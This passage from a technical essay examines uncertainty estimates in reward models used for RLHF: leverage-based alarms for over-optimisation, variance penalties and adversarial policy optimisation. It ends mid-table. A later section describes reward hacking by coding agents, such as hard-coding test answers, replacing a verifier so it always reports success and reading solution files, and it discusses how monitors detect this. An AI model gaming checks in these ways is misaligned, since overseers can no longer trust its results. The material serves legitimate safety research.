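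With 10,000 such answers and a label noise of 0.5, the layer predicts 0.8 for agreement with an epistemic scale of about 0.008. Training against this score produces a model that agrees with everyone. Half of its answers are wrong and its average reward is zero, but the layer still predicts 0.8 with the same narrow interval, an error 100 times the epistemic scale.

Weighting the calibration data by likelihood ratios, as conformal methods for covariate shift do, would help here only if the ratios were computed from the full text. The covariate shift assumption holds for the text, because people would still rate each answer as before, but it fails for the features φ, because answers with the same φ now have a different average quality.

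### Rewards that are not linear in the features

Suppose an answer of ℓ thousand words has a true reward of 2ℓ − ℓ², which rises with length up to 1,000 words and falls beyond that. A straight line cannot fit this reward. If the training answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 words, the best-fitting line is ℓ + 1/6, so the layer predicts a higher reward for longer answers at every length.

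The line is within 0.17 of the true reward throughout the training range, and with a label noise of 0.5 this misfit adds only about 2 per cent to the variance of the residuals. But at 3,000 words the line predicts a reward of 3.17, while the true reward is −3.

| Features | Training answers | Typical prediction at 3,000 words | Epistemic scale | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | 3.17 | 0.14 | 6.17 |
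| Length | 100,000 | 3.17 | 0.014 | 6.17 |
| Length and its square | 1,000 | −3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Length and its square | 100,000 | −3 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

These figures assume an intercept and a very weak prior. If length is the only feature, a hundred times as much data makes the epistemic scale ten times smaller but leaves the error unchanged. Adding the square of the length corrects the prediction and makes the interval much wider, because curves that fit the data about equally well can differ widely beyond it.

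The 3,000-word answer has a leverage of 76/n, which is 19 times the training maximum of 4/n, whatever the size of the data set. Its leverage still marks it as unusual, but the interval computed from that leverage is far too narrow.

This is a general property of models with a fixed number of features. Once the training vectors span the feature space, repeating the data set k times divides the leverage of every new answer by roughly k, even if no training answer resembles it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect with a Gaussian process approximated by a finite set of features. Its intervals in a region without data were wide after training on 1,000 points, but after training on a million points from the same distribution they were as narrow as those inside the data. An exact Gaussian process with a suitable kernel stays uncertain in such a region.

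### Errors that reward models share

Length and formatting also mislead real reward models, and training several of them does not solve the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. But on summaries and chat answers, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best.

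Disagreement of this kind is useful, and ensembles of five models did better than single models. On one summarisation task, answers selected by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's answers 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when the members shared a pretraining seed and 85.3 per cent for a single model.

All ensemble members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning, about half of the chat answers contained lists, compared with only about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source, which amplified a slight preference in the data. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All members scored these changes as improvements, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the errors.

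*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result theoretically. As an ensemble grows, its models' independent errors average out, and the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the models' average reward. Any bias in that average carries over to the policy.

A Bayesian linear head is more exposed to shared errors than these ensembles. Each draw from its posterior is a different weight vector on the same extractor, so all the draws share the extractor's pretraining and fine-tuning. Other last-layer methods have the same limitation. Ono and colleagues, for example, perturb only the head because they ran out of memory when computing a separate full-network gradient for each answer, even with fairly small reward models.

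Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that future work use methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data. Leverage does this in part, and might flag summaries of twice the usual length. A change in how often the policy writes lists is harder to detect, because each answer with a list resembles answers in the training data. The chat reward models trained on about 22,000 pairs of answers, and at a rate of 8 per cent, roughly 3,500 of those answers contained lists.

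### Selection by the optimiser

Intervals that are calibrated for a randomly chosen answer can be miscalibrated for the highest-scoring answer. If 16 answers have equal true rewards and their scores have independent standard normal errors, the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error, and its score is on average 1.77 standard deviations too high. Its error exceeds 1.96 with probability 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or about one third, compared with 2.5 per cent for a random answer. A nominal 95 per cent interval therefore contains its true reward only about 67 per cent of the time.

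Real differences in quality reduce the effect. If the true rewards are normal with standard deviation S and the errors have standard deviation E, the winner's score is too high by an average of

1.77 · E² / √(S² + E²)

This is 1.25E when S equals E, and 0.56E when S is three times E. The overestimate is also smaller when the errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overestimate in the example with equal rewards is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because an error that all the candidates share doesn't affect which one is selected.

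Selection also favours answers with uncertain scores. In the earlier two-feature example, the epistemic scale was 0.05 for ordinary prose and 0.25 for code. If one code answer and 15 prose answers have equal true reward and independent errors, the code answer gets the highest score more than a third of the time, compared with one time in 16 if all the scales were equal.

Reinforcement learning can search much more widely than best-of-16. Suppose that all the true weights are zero, that the prior is very weak, and that a policy could produce any feature vector with leverage h. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the highest predicted reward it could reach is

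√h · √(mₙᵀΛₙmₙ)

Here mₙ is entirely noise, and the second factor is typically √d times the noise standard deviation. The policy could therefore find an answer whose reward is overestimated by about √d epistemic scales, or 64 scales with 4,096 features. The actual figure would be lower because real text cannot produce every feature vector, but an interval of two standard deviations still protects little against such a search.

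*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares this shift to selective inference, the branch of statistics that deals with conclusions about quantities chosen after looking at the data. Its methods usually widen intervals to account for the choice.

### Why a correct posterior would be immune

Bayesians can reasonably reply that a correctly specified posterior needs no correction for selection, because it already conditions on all the labels. The scores are computed from those labels, so learning which answer scores highest adds no information about w. Given the labels, the expected true reward of the highest-scoring answer is its predicted reward mₙᵀφ, as for any other answer. The same holds for the answers of a policy trained on the scores, if the policy has no other information about w.

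The prior makes this possible by shrinking the scores. Suppose 16 true rewards and their errors are all independent standard normal draws. The highest raw score averages 2.50, but the winner's true reward averages 1.25. The posterior mean halves every score, so it also averages 1.25 for the winner, and the 95 per cent posterior intervals contain the winner's true reward 95 per cent of the time.

However, this guarantee holds only on average over true rewards drawn from the prior. If we apply the same prior to 16 answers whose true rewards are all zero, shrinkage halves the overestimate of the winner's reward, but the posterior mean still averages 0.88, which is 1.25 posterior standard deviations too high.

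A Bayesian layer on a reward model does not meet the conditions for immunity to distribution shift. Developers choose the prior Λ₀ = λI for convenience and have no reason to think the true weights are equally variable in every direction. The extractor and the head may also have learned from the same labels, and the noise often has unequal variance or is correlated.

The most serious problem is that the true reward is not exactly linear in φ. Selection favours any error that raises the score, including the approximation error w*ᵀφ − r*, which the epistemic variance leaves out. Suppose 16 answers have equal true rewards, an epistemic scale of 0.1, and independent approximation errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total error then has a standard deviation of 0.51, so the selected answer's score exceeds its true reward by 0.90 on average, or nine times the epistemic scale. More labels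 would shrink the epistemic scale but barely reduce this overestimate.

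## Using the variance as an alarm for over-optimisation

Even when the reported intervals are far too narrow, leverage may still be higher for over-optimised answers than for ordinary ones, and that difference is enough for an alarm. The layer uses the same noise estimate for every answer, so the answers with the widest intervals are those with the highest leverage, and an error in the estimate doesn't change which answers are flagged.

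### Setting up the alarm

Before any optimisation, the developer needs a baseline for leverage. With the reward model frozen and the layer fitted, they sample a few thousand answers from the starting policy, on prompts outside the training data, and record the leverage of each. Ordinary new answers would exceed a threshold based on training answers too often, because the fit has already lowered the leverage of the training answers. If the layer was fitted to comparisons, the developer should first subtract the average features of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt from each answer's features, which removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

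A natural threshold is the 99th percentile of these leverages, which about 1 per cent of the starting policy's answers will exceed. If the percentile is estimated from 2,000 answers, only 20 lie above it, so the true share of answers above the threshold could be between about 0.6 and 1.5 per cent.

During training, the developer computes the leverage of the policy's current answers at regular intervals, always on the same prompts, because a batch with more unusual questions could otherwise look like a change in the policy. Wolf and colleagues checked their policies on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They compared whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards because averages miss differences among the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training. Besides the average leverage, a developer can similarly log the share of answers above the threshold and the leverage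 of the top tenth of answers by proxy reward.

The last step is to have people or a stronger model judge random samples of flagged and unflagged answers, preferably against the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. Leverage measures only how unusual an answer is, so these judgements are needed to show whether it is worse. If leverage rises and quality holds up, the policy has found good answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and these are worth labelling. Adding the labels to the layer lowers leverage, so the threshold needs recomputing afterwards. If quality falls while leverage stays flat, the reward model has an error that the layer cannot detect, so waiting for the alarm will not help.

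In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent the pairs on which their reward model was uncertain to a strong language model and used the reward model's judgement for the rest. On reward model benchmarks, this did significantly better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. An audit still needs to include some unflagged answers, because any failures the alarm misses will be among them.

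### Uncertainty during a training run

The most direct test of such an alarm dates from 2024. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each answer as

b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where M = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum runs over both answers in every training pair, and b is a constant. The whole expression is b times the square root of the leverage, so it ranks answers exactly as the epistemic scale of a Bayesian linear head with Λₙ = M would. Because M is built from individual answers rather than the differences between paired answers, the expression measures how familiar an answer's features are rather than how well the comparisons determine its reward.

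They ran the test on Anthropic HH, which contains dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. A 13-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs, and they then mislabelled 30 per cent of the pairs at random. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on these pairs. To provoke the most severe over-optimisation, they trained a policy against the proxy for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, logging samples every 10 steps.

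On both data sets, the uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, and on TL;DR its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five such models did not help.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues chose small ensemble members so that their combined size would roughly match the 7-billion-parameter proxy, and they suspect that these small models learned the preferences poorly. The result favours leverage on one larger model over an ensemble of smaller ones that uses similar memory, but it does not show that leverage beats an ensemble of equally good models.

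An appendix to the same paper contains a test of Bayesian uncertainty on last-layer features. The uncertainty is the variance of a Gaussian process, computed from 2,000 randomly chosen training points. With a linear kernel, this is Bayesian linear regression. On Anthropic HH, the variance behaved much like the paper's main measure. On TL;DR, it rose significantly between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, so an alarm based on it would have gone off too early.

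The small sample may be the cause. The appendix describes both a linear kernel and a more flexible one without stating which produced the plots. If it was the linear one, 2,000 points could cover at most 2,000 of the 4,096 directions in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's features. The other directions would keep their full prior variance, and a harmless change of style could move answers into them. The main measure used every answer in the preference data. This is also sensible for a Normal-Gamma layer, because extra answers do not enlarge its matrix.

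### Correlation and thresholds

These results are encouraging, but they are plots without correlation coefficients, and even a high correlation would prove little. As training goes on, a policy's answers move away from the training data and the gap between proxy and gold reward grows. Any two quantities that rise with the number of steps will correlate. If each is the same upward trend plus independent noise, and the trend's standard deviation is three times that of the noise, their correlation is 0.9, even though neither gives any information about the other beyond the step number. Answer length or the KL divergence might have tracked the gap just as well.

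Two tests can separate these explanations. The first compares answers from the same training step to see whether those with higher leverage have larger gaps. The second trains another policy directly on the gold reward. This policy's answers will also become less familiar, but it cannot over-optimise the proxy. If the alarm rises just as fast in this run, it is detecting change rather than over-optimisation.

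According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of language reward models on random resamples of the data and found that the ensembles' uncertainty was only weakly related to their error. Choosing new comparisons by uncertainty also did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving partly blamed the similarity of the ensemble members, which all came from one pretrained model. Draws from a last-layer posterior are even more similar to one another.

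Even if uncertainty correlates with the gap between proxy and gold reward, the correlation doesn't provide a threshold for stopping. Suppose the proxy reward rises as A·d, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' parabola, d(A − B·d). The gap is then B·d², which grows from the first step, but the gold reward keeps improving until d = A/(2B). The gap at that peak is A²/(4B), which depends on constants that differ between reward models, so even an uncertainty measure that tracked the gap perfectly would not show when to stop. The 99th percentile of the starting policy's leverage controls false alarms at the start of training, but it has no particular connection to the peak.

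Other detectors also have difficulty identifying when reward hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked AI agents to find the step at which it began in six training runs. General-purpose coding agents often recognised that hacking had occurred, but their estimates of when it began varied widely. Some reacted too early to superficial changes, and others noticed only after the policy was using the shortcut nearly everywhere. A purpose-built system came closest to the true starting points.

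### Distance from the starting policy's answers

More recent detectors measure how far the policy's answers have moved in feature space. *InfoRM* grouped the trained policy's answers into clusters and compared each cluster's centre with the nearest answer from the starting policy. Miao and colleagues later replaced this with a significance test on each answer's Mahalanobis distance D from the starting policy's answers. If the starting policy's answers have Gaussian features in k dimensions, their D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The test flags an answer if the probability of a distance at least that large is below 1 per cent, which with 128 features means a D² above about 168. The alarm is the share of flagged answers, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

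In runs against a standard reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used the rise to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On two data sets, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than both a policy trained without early stopping and one trained with a KL penalty. This is stronger evidence for the alarm than a correlation would be, because acting on the alarm improved the policy.

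The features came from a separate reward model with an information bottleneck. The result may not carry over to leverage in a standard reward model, where outliers are a less reliable sign of reward hacking. A developer can still leave the reward model unchanged and build a second model to monitor the policy.

Scaling by the covariance was essential for separating reward-hacked answers from normal ones. With Euclidean distance, the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for all answers. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 1 in the second feature is ten standard deviations, but it barely changes the Euclidean distance. Leverage has the same scaling as the Mahalanobis distance, so it would reflect the shift.

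The chi-squared threshold is less attractive because it relies on the features being Gaussian. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers come from a group whose features have 20 per cent more variance than average in every direction, and the other half from a group with 20 per cent less. With 128 features, the test would flag about 11 per cent of ordinary answers instead of 1 per cent. Miao and colleagues make the features closer to Gaussian by discarding extreme answers before estimating the covariance. Taking the threshold from held-out answers avoids the Gaussian assumption.

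It is also unclear which failures these distances detect. GPT-4 labelled an answer as reward-hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused out of excessive caution or strayed far from the question. A fluent answer with invented sources meets none of these criteria, so the experiments do not show whether the distances would detect it.

The policy's hidden states may also reveal over-optimisation. In the case where a reward model had learned to overrate apologies, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared these states on eight over-optimised answers and eight normal ones, and found clear differences. The sample is tiny and comes from a single failure, but leverage might well miss that error.

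### Single flags and batch averages

Most alarms on single answers will be false if exploits are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of answers exploit the reward model, and a detector flags 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 answers, it flags 80 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 other answers, so only 14 per cent of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8 per cent while the detector still caught 80 per cent of exploits.

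A real detector comes close to these figures. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to detect exploits in transcripts of AI agents working in a computer terminal. It detects 83 per cent of exploits at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. About a third of the transcripts in their data contain an exploit, so roughly 89 per cent of the transcripts it flags contain one. If only 1 per cent of all transcripts contained an exploit, that figure would drop to 14 per cent.

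Actual exploit rates vary widely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a sibling model with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. With the detector that catches 80 per cent of exploits and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other cases, 9 per cent of flags would be right for the first model and 72 per cent for the second. An alarm is therefore least reliable early in training, when exploits are rarer and a warning would be most useful.

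The share of flagged answers in a batch is more dependable than any single flag. If a fraction p of answers are exploits, the expected share is

0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p

In a batch of 1,000 independent answers without exploits, the share of flagged answers is 5 per cent, with a standard error of 0.7 points. If 10 per cent of answers are exploits, the share rises to 12.5 per cent, about 11 standard errors higher. An increase this large shows the developer that the policy has changed, but not which of the flagged answers are exploits.

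Low exploit rates are hard to detect even in batches. An exploit rate of 1 per cent raises the alarm rate by 0.75 percentage points, and detecting a rise of that size at three standard errors takes about 7,600 answers. Several answers to the same prompt provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts, because their leverages are correlated. More seriously, averaging reduces random error but not bias. If the policy adopts a harmless new format that raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to 12.5 per cent, the batch will have the same expected alarm rate as one in which a tenth of the answers are exploits.

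Only the judged samples can distinguish these cases. Suppose the developer has 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers judged when the exploit rate is 1 per cent. About 14 of the flagged answers will be exploits, and most likely none of the unflagged ones will. But finding none among 100 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would mean some 280 missed exploits among the 9,425 unflagged answers, far more than the 80 that the detector flagged. Ruling out more than about 30 missed exploits would take around 1,000 judgements of unflagged answers. With only a few hundred judgements, a developer can estimate what share of flagged answers are exploits, but not how many exploits the detector misses.

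### Exploits outside the reward model

Leverage exists only where a learned reward head computes the score from features. In much reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, the reward comes from a program, such as a set of unit tests. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) collects examples of agents that exploited such checks. One agent, asked to write a program that groups documents, hard-coded the expected groups for the known test inputs. Another replaced the function that verified its answer with one that always reports success. Others altered a time limit or read the solution from a file.

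In these cases there is no uncertainty in the score for a variance to measure. The tests did pass, so the program returned the right score, and the fault lies in what the tests check or in the agent's access to them. A developer could run a preference-trained reward model on the same transcripts, but its leverage would measure uncertainty about what people like, and code with a hard-coded answer may not have unusually high leverage.

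Detectors for these exploits usually analyse the transcript. Quan and colleagues tested six language models on 5,021 examples without extra training. The best model gave a random exploit a higher suspicion score than a random honest answer 96 per cent of the time. At a common threshold, however, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2 to 35.3 per cent, and the four strongest models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on agents that used tools over many steps.

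These detectors may also depend on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed it from the transcripts, their detection rate fell from 83 to 9 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. A detector trained without the reasoning reached only 23 per cent.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) monitors coding agents through their internal activations instead. A difference-in-means probe subtracts the average activation on honest examples from the average on reward-hacking ones, then scores new activations by how far they lie along the resulting direction. The paper reports that such probes make monitoring easy. Unlike leverage, the probes require labelled examples of reward hacking, so a developer can build one only after finding some.

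## Lowering the reward where the model is uncertain

An alarm leaves the training reward as it is. A penalty lowers the reward of uncertain answers, so the policy gains less by moving towards them. Let μ be an answer's predicted reward and s its epistemic standard deviation. Most penalties take one of two forms:

Lower confidence bound: μ − k·s

Variance penalty: μ − γ·s²

The multiplier k has no unit, but γ must change if the developer rescales the reward. The table shows the results of both rules for the earlier two-feature example, using the epistemic scale as s and k = 1.98, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval.

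| Features φ | Predicted reward | Lower confidence bound | Variance penalty, γ = 5 | Variance penalty, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ordinary prose | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| (0, 1), ordinary code | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| (1, 3), unfamiliar | 3.99 | 2.50 | 1.17 | −1.66 |

The unfamiliar answer at (1, 3) still ranks first under the bound and the weaker variance penalty, but last under the stronger one.

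### Deriving the variance penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty by imagining an adversary who distorts the reward model's beliefs. Let p be the posterior distribution of one answer's reward. The adversary replaces p with another distribution Q that has a lower mean, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

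To solve this, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, which is p reweighted towards low rewards. Expanding KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log C + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

Only the last term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If p is Gaussian, then C = exp(−μ/β + s²/(2β²)), and the effective reward becomes

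μ − s²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with γ = 1/(2β). The adversary lowers the mean by s²/β, and the KL term adds half of that back.

The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the lowest reward that p allows as β shrinks towards zero. This connects three rules that Coste and colleagues tried on ensembles: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. For an ensemble, the exact formula never falls below the lowest member's score, but the Gaussian version can.

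The penalty has a large effect on the optimal policy, because the policy depends on the exponential of the reward divided by β. With β = 0.1 and no penalty, optimisation multiplies the odds of the answer at (1, 3) relative to ordinary prose by exp(30), or about 10¹³. With the penalty, the factor is 6.5.

The derivation does not prove that a penalty is the right response to uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the opposite sign, μ + s²/(2β), by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging it over the posterior. A developer who wants to maximize expected reward minus the usual KL penalty on the policy should use μ alone, because the variance does not enter that objective. Penalizing uncertainty makes sense if a drop in answer quality does more harm than an equal rise does good, or if the developer doubts the posterior.

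Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy. This leaves one fewer setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two values need not be equal.

### When the noise variance is unknown

Hahami and colleagues recommend Bayesian last layers partly because a Gaussian posterior makes the variance penalty exact. The posterior is Gaussian under the Laplace approximation for comparisons and in regression with a known noise variance. In the Normal-Gamma layer, however, the reward has a Student-t distribution with 2aₙ degrees of freedom, so E[exp(−r/β)] is infinite and the variance penalty is not exact.

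The Student-t density shrinks only as a power of the distance from the mean, while exp(−r/β) grows exponentially as r falls. Their product therefore grows without limit, and its integral diverges. This makes the effective reward minus infinity for every answer with any leverage, whatever the value of β, so the rule cannot rank answers.

The noise precision τ shows where the infinity comes from. For a fixed τ, the expectation is finite:

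exp(−μ/β + h/(2β²τ))

As τ approaches zero, this grows faster than any power of 1/τ, while the Gamma density of τ falls only as τ^(aₙ−1). The posterior gives a tiny probability to the labels being almost pure noise, and that case dominates the average. A footnote in Hahami and colleagues' paper states that the formula requires this kind of expectation to exist.

For most answers the problem doesn't matter in practice. For the ordinary code answer at (0, 1), with an epistemic scale of 0.25 and β = 0.1, the product of density and exponential peaks 2.6 scales below the mean, then falls until 39 scales below the mean, where it starts to rise again. The region beyond that point has posterior probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. With 60,000 degrees of freedom instead of 104, the second rise starts about 24,000 scales below the mean.

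The product has this dip only if s/β is less than about half the square root of the degrees of freedom. With β = 0.1, the epistemic scale must be below 0.51 in the two-feature example. The answer at (1, 3) has a scale of 0.75, so its product rises continuously as the reward falls. With 60,000 labels, the limit is about 12, which few answers are likely to reach.

One way to get a finite result is to assume that rewards cannot fall below some floor. The table shows the effective reward for both answers with β = 0.1.

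| Distribution of the reward | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, no floor | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| Student-t, floor at −5 | 0.67 | −0.3 |
| Student-t, floor at −10 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Student-t, floor at −20 | 0.67 | −7.3 |

The floor doesn't change the result for the familiar answer but almost entirely determines it for the unfamiliar one. A floor is therefore reasonable only if the rewards have a minimum, as ratings from 1 to 5 do.

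The Gaussian result of 1.17 is no better justified. The adversary's distribution for that answer is centred 7.5 standard deviations below the mean, and a Gaussian gives a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to values at least that far below it. A few thousand held-out labels can test a 95 per cent interval, but no realistic data set could test the shape of the distribution that far from the mean. So the size of the penalty on the most uncertain answers depends on an assumption that the developer cannot check.

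Simulation hides the divergence, because averaging exp(−r/β) over 1,000 rewards drawn from the posterior always gives a finite effective reward. With β = 0.1, that effective reward lies between the lowest draw and 0.69 above that draw, so it mostly reflects one extreme draw.

The simplest remedy is the Gaussian approximation suggested earlier for large data sets, which fixes the noise variance at bₙ/aₙ and gives

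μ − (bₙ/aₙ)h/(2β)

The alternative is to use a quantile, which does not depend on the far tail. The lower confidence bound in the first table is the 2.5 per cent quantile of the Student-t distribution. For heavy-tailed distributions, Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. In the two-feature example, the average over the worst 5 per cent lies 2.09 scales below the mean.

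### Heavy tails and the KL penalty on the policy

The same mathematics limits what an ordinary KL penalty can do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's answers, a policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential.

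In their construction, the policy raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. If the reference policy produces such scores with probability P, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P)

For a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, log(1/P) grows like ν log t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, log(1/P) grows in proportion to t and the divergence does not vanish.

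Reversing the sign gives the adversary in Hahami and colleagues' rule. The adversary can lower the mean by any amount with almost no penalty by moving a probability of c/t to rewards below −t, so the effective reward is minus infinity.

If a policy's extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, its average proxy reward can rise without limit while its true reward stays near the starting policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

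Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns the tails of the distribution of scores across the answers a policy could write, while the layer's Student-t distribution describes uncertainty about one answer's reward. A Student-t posterior is therefore not evidence that the policy will fail in the way the theorem describes.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, though less clearly light-tailed on random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of answers would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

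Light tails alone do not prevent over-optimisation, since gold rewards still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors are not independent of true quality, so the answers with the most inflated scores also tend to be worse. They note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, but clipping rewards can cause harm where extreme outcomes matter.

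### Long feature vectors

The two penalties behave very differently when a policy can make features larger. If a feature vector is multiplied by c, both the predicted reward and its standard deviation grow by a factor of c, so the rules become

Lower confidence bound: c(μ − k·s)

Variance penalty: cμ − c²s²/(2β)

The bound is linear in c. If μ is more than k standard deviations above zero, the bound rises without limit as c grows, even though the uncertainty grows too. The variance penalty instead gives a parabola, which peaks at c = βμ/s² and then falls.

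In the two-feature example, Λₙ = diag(100, 4) and bₙ/aₙ = 0.25. An answer at (0, c) has a predicted reward of c and an epistemic scale of 0.25c. The bound at 1.98 scales is about 0.50c, so a policy trained on it still gains by making the code feature ever larger. The variance penalty gives

c − c²/(32β)

This peaks at c = 16β, where its value is 8β, and returns to zero at c = 32β. With β = 0.1, the peak is at c = 1.6, a little beyond the training answers, which all have c = 1.

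That peak is close to the data, but its position depends on β and on the number of labels. With β = 0.01 it moves to c = 0.16, and an ordinary code answer gets a lowered reward of −2.1. In the prose direction, which has 99 labels, the peak for β = 0.1 is at c = 40. Since s² is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the peak moves further out as labels accumulate, but more labels on ordinary answers provide no evidence that the reward stays linear that far away.

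A larger k can also stop the bound from rising. Over all possible feature vectors, the bound has a finite maximum only if

k ≥ √(mₙᵀΛₙmₙ / (bₙ/aₙ))

The right-hand side is 20.2 in the example. With a multiplier that large, the posterior region contains the zero weight vector, so no answer can score above zero. The bound then prevents runaway optimisation only because it removes every incentive to improve.

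The final normalisation step in Llama-style reward models avoids most of this problem, because it limits the length of φ. Suppose every feature vector in the example had length √10, the length of (1, 3). Pure prose would get 2.82 under the bound and 3.01 under the variance penalty with β = 0.1, while pure code would get 1.60 and 0.04. Both rules would then score the well-covered direction higher, with a larger gap under the variance penalty.

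Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined. Under the variance penalty, uncertainty about this constant subtracts the same extra amount from every answer's reward, so the ranking does not change. Under the bound, it removes most of the difference between the penalties for confident and uncertain answers, unless the developer computes s from differences between answers.

### Errors with narrow intervals

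Neither rule can correct an error that the variance does not reflect. In the earlier example of a policy that agrees with every user, the layer overestimates the average reward by 0.8. The bound subtracts 0.016, and the variance penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts 0.0003. A multiplier of 100 in the bound would remove the error, but it would also lower the reward for an ordinary code answer in the two-feature example by 25.

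The same happens in the earlier length example with 1,000 training answers. The bound lowers the predicted reward of the 3,000-word answer from 3.17 to 2.89, and the variance penalty lowers it only to 3.07. Either way, the answer still looks far better than any in the training data.

### One worst case for the whole policy

Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), the training method in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, does not penalise each answer separately. It considers every weight vector in an ellipsoid around the trained head ŵ,

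(w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b²

where M is the matrix from the paper's leverage measure. It then trains the policy against whichever of these heads gives it the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference answers.

Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers. The policy's average lead over them is wᵀg, and its lowest value in the ellipsoid is

ŵᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

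which occurs at

w = ŵ − bM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO is therefore a lower confidence bound on the policy's average lead. Suppose a policy in the two-feature example differs from the reference answers only by writing more code. If the ellipsoid matches the layer's 1.98-scale bound, the worst head has a code weight of 0.50 instead of 1.00 and an unchanged prose weight. The policy still gains half a point for each unit of code, so AdvPO has the same weakness as the bound when features can grow.

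Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that this penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties on each answer. If half the policy's answers have one unit more code than the references and half have one unit less, g is zero and AdvPO subtracts nothing, while separate penalties would lower the reward of both halves. An error in the code weight would raise the scores of one half and lower those of the other equally, so it would not affect the average.

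The AdvPO experiments used reward models trained on human preferences, with 200 test prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and people decided when its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. The table shows how often the first method's answers won and lost.

| Comparison | HH: won | HH: lost | TL;DR: won | TL;DR: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
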